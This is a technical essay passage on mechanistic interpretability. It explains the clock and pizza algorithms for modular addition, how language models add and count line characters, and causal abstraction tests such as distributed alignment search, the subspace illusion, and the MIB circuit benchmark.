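If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the units have values of 0.72 and 0.18. The values that attention heads move have the same form.

Such units are readable only if the detectors are usually close to 0 or 1, so training included a penalty of v(1 − v) on each value v. This penalty is zero for a detector that switches between 0 and 1 as the text requires, but also for one stuck at 1, and training tended to produce stuck detectors. Requiring each detector to vary by a minimum amount fixed this. In the resulting model, 78 per cent of the MLP detectors and 50 per cent of the attention value channels were usually close to 0 or 1 and varied with context, and the model performed as well as a conventional one.

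Knowing when a unit is active doesn't reveal everything it does. Only about half of the MLP detectors wrote something that matched a recognisable category of words, and abstract concepts were still spread over many units. The design constrains what attention heads move, but it doesn't explain why they attend where they do.

Oskin then added a penalty for units that are active at the same time. This reduced a concept that had involved 562 units to one unit that could be edited directly, and shortened the explanation of a prediction from about a thousand small contributions to a short list. Ordinary performance didn't suffer. But the penalty works by stopping units from sharing building blocks, and a model may need shared blocks to combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Oskin acknowledges this drawback but hasn't yet measured it.

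## What does the algorithm add to a list of variables?

Two networks can represent the same quantities and compute with them in different ways. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn this task perfectly, so the only open question is how they compute the answers.

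### Adding angles

Trained networks often place the numbers evenly around a circle. With w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the embedding of a number a is

E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa))

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which wrap around in the same way as the sum. The network has only coordinates, not angles, but the angle-addition formulas give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

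sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the clock, 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. To score a candidate answer c, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct sum, but with p = 59 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.994. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network therefore does the same addition on several circles at once, each with a different k. With k = 3, 17 and 44, the correct sum scores 3 in total, and an answer that is off by one scores 0.69.

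Nanda and colleagues described this method in 2023 after reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. It later became known as the clock algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

The formulas require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies its values by weights that depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both learned to add modulo 59, and both had circular embeddings. (Only about a third of all the one-layer networks they trained did.)

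They concluded that the ordinary network used the clock algorithm, while the other took the average of the two points:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. On the clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both give 1. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre at 15 degrees, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre at 195 degrees, on the other side of the same line. The network must therefore identify the line and ignore the side. Absolute values are enough for this, and a network can build them from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then recovers the full angle, which gives

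score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the disc into slices. Its score differs from the clock's only by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. This factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so no later step can use the midpoint to distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10.

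The formula therefore predicts which sums a pizza network will get wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with constant attention then got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, and none when the inputs differed by certain amounts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. With three circles, that network's accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A probe for a number's position on the circle would work equally well on both networks, so its accuracy would not reveal these differences.

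McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that both networks use versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each k narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several values of k singles out one. On this view, clock and pizza are only different implementations of the step that computes each group.

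In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. They grouped first-layer neurons by k and looked at their inputs. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as averaging would produce. A clock network's points should lie only on the rim. Hundreds of other trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers argue that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

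This is good evidence against the name "clock" for the ordinary network. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why only one of the two networks failed on nearly opposite numbers. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how much detail an algorithm's description has to include.

### How language models add ordinary numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in three language models trained on general text. They found that the hidden state at a number a is roughly a linear function of a itself and of the pairs

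cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 distinguishes odd from even. An ordinary helix combines a line with one circle, while this representation combines a line with four.

To test whether the models use the helix, they patched in the fitted helix instead of the real state. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and blocks from layer 19 on turn it into the answer.

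This looks like the clock algorithm, but the researchers could not find the step that multiplies the sines and cosines. They know its inputs and outputs and which layers perform it, but that the model multiplies them is a hypothesis.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons, partly in the same models, and reached a different conclusion. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons follow rules such as "the first number is even". Many such neurons each slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their rule, and the correct answer, 158, gets the most support overall. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

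About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for accurate answers, and 91 per cent of these neurons matched a rule the researchers had defined. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. The model's wrong answers had more applicable neurons than its right ones, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules apply. In total, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support when the model was wrong.

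Lindsey and colleagues gave a third account in 2025, using attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another computes the last digit from 6 and 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

| Account | Models | Problems | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helices | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of two numbers up to 99 | Patching in fitted helices |
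| Bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division | Switching off neurons by rule |
| Two parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of two-digit numbers | Attribution graphs |

These accounts agree more about the variables than about the operation. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity also repeats with period 10, like one of the circles in the helix. Claude's last-digit path needs the same period-10 information, and Claude's estimate of size could come from the helix's line or from its circle with period 100.

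The disagreement is about whether the model first builds one representation of the sum, which later layers read, or combines the outputs of many separate rules. The patching results favour a shared representation in GPT-J. But the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. One could test this by replacing the helix for the sum and checking whether the later rule-following neurons all change to match. The neurons should not change in this way if they work from the original two numbers instead.

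### Counting the characters in a line

Character counting for line breaks in fixed-width text is a clearer case of a model operating on a curved representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. "Tin" would fit after a space, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line.

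A linear probe could read the character count almost perfectly after layer 1 (R² = 0.985), even though the model's representation of the count spans more than one direction. When the researchers averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance. When they replaced the average for the true count with that for another count within those six dimensions, the model broke the line in a different place.

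The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width by rotation. In a simplified version, the current count i and the width n are points on a circle, at angles θi and θn. An attention head rotates the first by θd, for some fixed distance d, and takes the dot product:

score = cos(θ(i + d − n))

The score peaks when n − i = d, that is, when d characters remain. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

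The real heads do something similar. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give an accurate estimate of the number remaining.

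Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A single flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

The researchers first tried probing and patching without an attribution graph, but made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A list of variables can therefore be wrong even when its probes work, and tracing the operation can help correct it.

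### Comparing two numbers

In September 2026, Hindupur and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unlike the model in the counting study, doesn't seem to rotate curves when it picks the larger of two numbers. Its states for two-digit numbers lie on a curve in layer 13, but changing the state at the first number along just one direction gave the expected first digit in 94 per cent of new trials.

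At the second number's last digit, the model adds the two values along nearly perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂:

state = f₁(first number) · v₁ + f₂(second number) · v₂

Both f₁ and f₂ increase roughly logarithmically with the number. Each pair of numbers is a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest.

MLP neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into one direction that encodes which position holds the larger number. Moving the state around the plane changed the model's choice as this account predicts. Freezing 12 of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLP blocks greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane.

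A model needs only the order of two numbers to pick the larger one, and a single direction preserves that order. But a head needs a response that peaks at one particular difference to detect that eight characters remain. A picture of the curve alone wouldn't show which of these operations the model performs.

These interventions don't show that the straight directions are necessary, so the model may also use the curve. The researchers also found several of the directions by training, which commonly risks learning shortcuts.

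### Predicting new cases and errors

Knowing the operation helps predict what a model will do on untested inputs. The heads that detect the end of a line respond to the difference between count and width, so they should work for any width in the range the curve covers. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these heads should also work with separators other than line breaks. The researchers also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting heads and make the model misjudge its position.

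*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested whether transformers add up evidence, using combinations missing from training. The 4,051-parameter models read symbols for a cause and two effects, and each effect matches the cause with some probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 on the cause. Two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree give even odds. For one set of symbols, training never included predicting the cause from both effects together. A model that had memorised combinations would have to guess there, but one that adds up evidence should still do well. The models' errors on these predictions were about ten times their errors over all positions, but far smaller than those of a random baseline.

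A better version of a known variable may not improve the answer if the rest of the computation stays the same. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but its overall accuracy was only 36.3 per cent. They then trained a small add-on to move the states for the month and the offset closer to ideal circles, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

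But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The training had therefore changed something important outside the circles it targeted.

The same experiment also supports the view that practical work doesn't always require knowing the algorithm. Todd and colleagues fixed many errors using only a description of what the states should look like, without needing to know what else had changed. A reliable reading may likewise be enough for monitoring or steering. In Smith and colleagues' tests, linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly without anyone having to explain how the model uses that information. Someone who wants Haiku to break a line early can replace its character count without knowing about the heads that read it.

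It is hard to know when such a reading is reliable, because tests cover only some of the inputs a model will receive. Someone who knows the operation a pizza network performs can list its weak pairs in advance, instead of discovering them one by one as they would if they knew only its overall accuracy. But Gurnee and colleagues say that their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts more complex than a count. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a monitor that people can test on the kinds of input it will receive.

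## How can a proposed mechanism be tested?

Two algorithms can compute the same answers in different ways, as the clock and pizza methods do for modular addition. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by intervening on the network and checking whether its answers change as that algorithm implies they should.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it as follows. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and pair each variable with a part of the network. Let τ translate the network's states into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this pairing if, for every input x and every intervention i,

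τ(network's state on x after i) = algorithm's state on τ(x) after τ(i)

If a proposed algorithm correctly describes a network, intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Researchers can't test every intervention on a large network, so they use interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results they can predict from the algorithm.

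### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes P = a + b and then adds c. On the base input 1, 2, 3, P is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, P is 9 and the answer is 15. If we replace only P in the base run with its value from the source run, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. Copying the activations that supposedly carry P from the source run into the base run should therefore make the network answer 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

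This one swap is weaker evidence than it looks. Each source number is 3 higher than the matching base number, so swapping any sum of two numbers raises the answer by 6. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

| What the copied part carries | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 19 |

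Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = swaps on which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have an interchange accuracy below 100 per cent. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that computes "and" for two true-or-false inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 tests. The network's output differed from the algorithm's on six of them, so its interchange accuracy was 81.25 per cent.

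Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on a GPT-2 Small they had fine-tuned to add numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the final sum. Between those layers, no sum of two numbers fitted fully. The sum a + b fitted best, probably because the model has read a but not c when it processes b.

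The hypothesis that a state carries the whole sum scored perfectly at every layer, but this is little evidence for it, because a swap that copies everything relevant from the source run will always produce the source's answer, even in a layer where the model hasn't added anything yet. Pîslar and colleagues then allowed different inputs to follow different algorithms. This described the middle layers better, though higher accuracy meant leaving more inputs without any proposed intermediate step.

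### Learning which directions to swap

A variable need not sit in a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another network for "and", which has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If h₁ carried the first input, copying it from the source should change the output from false to true. But the copied value is 0.60, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays false. The swap fails because the weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both. Rotating the state back makes the first coordinate x₁ and the second x₂, and every swap then gives the expected output.

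Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is

new h = h(base) + Rᵀ(R · h(source) − R · h(base))

The swap replaces the state's component in a k-dimensional subspace, defined by R, and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay frozen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca and also used training to choose how many dimensions to swap.

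Geiger and colleagues tested this method on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the first layer, the learned subspaces reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent for this algorithm, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the swaps used for training, so they may be somewhat too high.

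The search itself can also produce some of the agreement. On random networks that performed the task at chance, it did not raise interchange accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was far larger than the input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful baseline.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can work by switching on a path the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and

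output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Only the third neuron affects the output here. The first varies with x but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

We now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), with x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the first two neurons don't normally carry x to the output. The swap used the variation in the disconnected first neuron to activate the dormant second one.

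Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLP blocks, whose inner activations have more dimensions than the residual stream, so the matrix that maps them back must map many directions to zero. In GPT-2 Small, on the John and Mary task, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the known circuit. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem. The same effect might explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where tracing doesn't locate it, since the edit could also work through a dormant path.

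In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had checked a direction by removing the part that doesn't affect the later weights' output and swapping along what was left. If most of the effect disappeared, they treated the direction as suspect. Wu and colleagues applied this check to (0, 0, 1), the neuron that carries x. Swapping along the whole direction gives 5, but swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8, so the check rejects the correct direction. The misleading direction gives 2.6 by the same calculation, so in this network the check penalizes the correct direction more than the misleading one.

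Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The suspicious MLP directions had interchange accuracies between 0 and 4.2 per cent, on a task that the model gets right 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the logit difference moved rather than interchange accuracy. Wu and colleagues interpret such low accuracies as a sign that the search found no relevant structure.

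That answers the GPT-2 example well, but high interchange accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. In the copying network, a swap along (1, 1, 0) gives the source's answer for every pair of numbers, so its interchange accuracy is 100 per cent. Setting the first two neurons to zero reveals the problem, because the output doesn't change.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a pathway. One can also describe the copying network as computing x − x + x, where the direction (1, 1, 0) contributes x, (1, −1, 0) contributes −x, and the third neuron contributes x. Wu and colleagues regard such cancelling contributions as facts about the network and think a method should be able to find them. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLP layers would represent a variable twice and then cancel it out.

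### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, so it assumes that a linear subspace carries each variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if R can be any reversible function. They proved that one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, for all swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

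- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each state still identifies the whole input. A flexible enough function can therefore compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and the third assumption guarantees that some state makes the network give that answer. Because the function itself does this computation, the match is not evidence of how the network computes its answers.

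The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second one, if we ignore rounding. Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm that completes sentences about two people by tracking the order of their names. With a nonlinear map, they reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights.

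A linear map gave more sensible results. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the map's interchange accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But the accuracy sometimes exceeded that performance, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

Testing on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a matching function exists, and that function may be a lookup table that doesn't work for unfamiliar names.

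A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss any causal variable that a model carries nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. That is some reassurance, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

### Several circuits, several algorithms

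Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that candidate explanations could be enumerated. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms do this. One checks that a or b is true but not both, and another checks separately for "a without b" and "b without a".

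The researchers searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that still gave every answer correctly after they removed the rest of the network, and found 85. They then counted the ways to assign logical operations such as "and" to each circuit's neurons that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. Second, they started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

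As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

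These tasks have only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so many different explanations can pass the tests. A language model must handle far more varied text, which should rule out more explanations. But it also has vastly more components, and nobody can enumerate its circuits. Méloux and colleagues examined one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

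### Faithful, complete and minimal

Researchers often propose a circuit without a full algorithm. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect objects by three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone does about as well as the model, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
- **Completeness:** the two stay similar after one removes the same components from both, so F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K) for every set K of components in C.
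- **Minimality:** every component matters in some situation. For each v in C, there is a set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes F.

In the earlier network, either of two heads, a and b, is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only a is faithful, but it isn't complete, because removing a breaks the circuit while the full model still answers through b. Adding b makes the circuit complete. Head b also passes the test for minimality, since removing it breaks the circuit once a is gone.

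All these scores depend on what replaces the removed components. Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" when the prompt mentions France, and subtracts 3 when it mentions Italy. Another component always adds 1, whichever country the prompt mentions. The model's logit difference is then 4 for France and −2 for Italy. A common measure of faithfulness, with ∅ for the model with everything replaced, is

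faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Replacing the other component's output with its output on the Italian prompt changes nothing, because both outputs are 1, so the circuit scores (4 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 1. Using zeros instead gives a score of (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Both scores are correct, but replacement with the Italian output tests only what distinguishes France from Italy, while using zeros tests everything that favours "Paris".

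### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on shared tasks and models. It measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections. One of its two circuit scores is the area between the curve of faithfulness against size and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so a score of 0 is best.

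The next table compares the circuits that attribution patching finds using three kinds of replacement value. The last column shows how well each method ranks the true connections above the others in a model trained to contain a known circuit. Higher scores are better.

| Replacement used to find the circuit | GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
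|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Value from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Trained constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Circuits found using values from another prompt score clearly best in the first three columns, but the benchmark also uses such values to score every circuit. This favours circuits found in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage disappears when the true circuit is known.

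A good score also doesn't show that a tiny circuit is enough. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the connections take up only 1 per cent of the range, so even if they recovered nothing, the score would rise by only about 0.01.

Attribution patching with gradients averaged over several steps did best overall. Patching each connection exactly did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, with 0.49 for indirect objects in Qwen. On the known circuit, it did worse than random choice (0.28). The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain the poor results. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only together.

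The benchmark's other part tests whether methods can find a given variable. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The source prompts change both the position and the letters, so swapping the position and swapping the letter should produce different answers. With distributed alignment search, interchange accuracy for the position reached 84 to 100 per cent at the best layer, depending on the model and dataset. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the state's ordinary coordinates.

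Addition was much harder. The proposed variable was the carried 1, as in 17 + 25. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search reached only 65 per cent at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. The models may not carry a 1, which would fit the accounts in which they add using helices or many small rules. Alternatively, they might represent the carry nonlinearly.

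Later entries improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped to find circuits. For locating variables, methods with nonlinear functions made the largest gains. Sutter and colleagues' result makes these gains hard to interpret, because a nonlinear method may find a variable that a rotation misses, or it may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The benchmark's hidden test set offers some protection against this on the indirect-object task, since its names don't appear in the training data. Barez and colleagues have since argued that the field needs standardised evaluation, and proposed a framework with five dimensions.

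### Is it a defect to have several explanations?

Explanations at different levels of detail can all be true. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. Swapping a subspace in layer 9 always had the effect predicted by an algorithm with a variable for "the first word implies the second". But the researchers could split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the state may hold both words before the network has compared them. They could not split the subspace for matching objects in their other network this way, so that network does seem to have computed the relation between the objects.

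The coarse description is good enough to predict BERT's answers after a swap, but it would mislead someone looking for the layer that compares the words.

Méloux and colleagues count explanations as conflicting only if they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms or different locations. Even then, they say, one could accept several explanations that predict and control the network equally well. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

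Whether this is acceptable depends on which interventions one cares about. Two explanations whose predictions match on every swap tested so far may give different predictions for the next one, as (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) do when the source changes from 4, 5, 6 to 4, 6, 9. The location matters most to someone who wants to change the model. If an engineer tries to stop the copying network from copying x by deleting its first two neurons, in the belief that they carry x, the network will still copy x.
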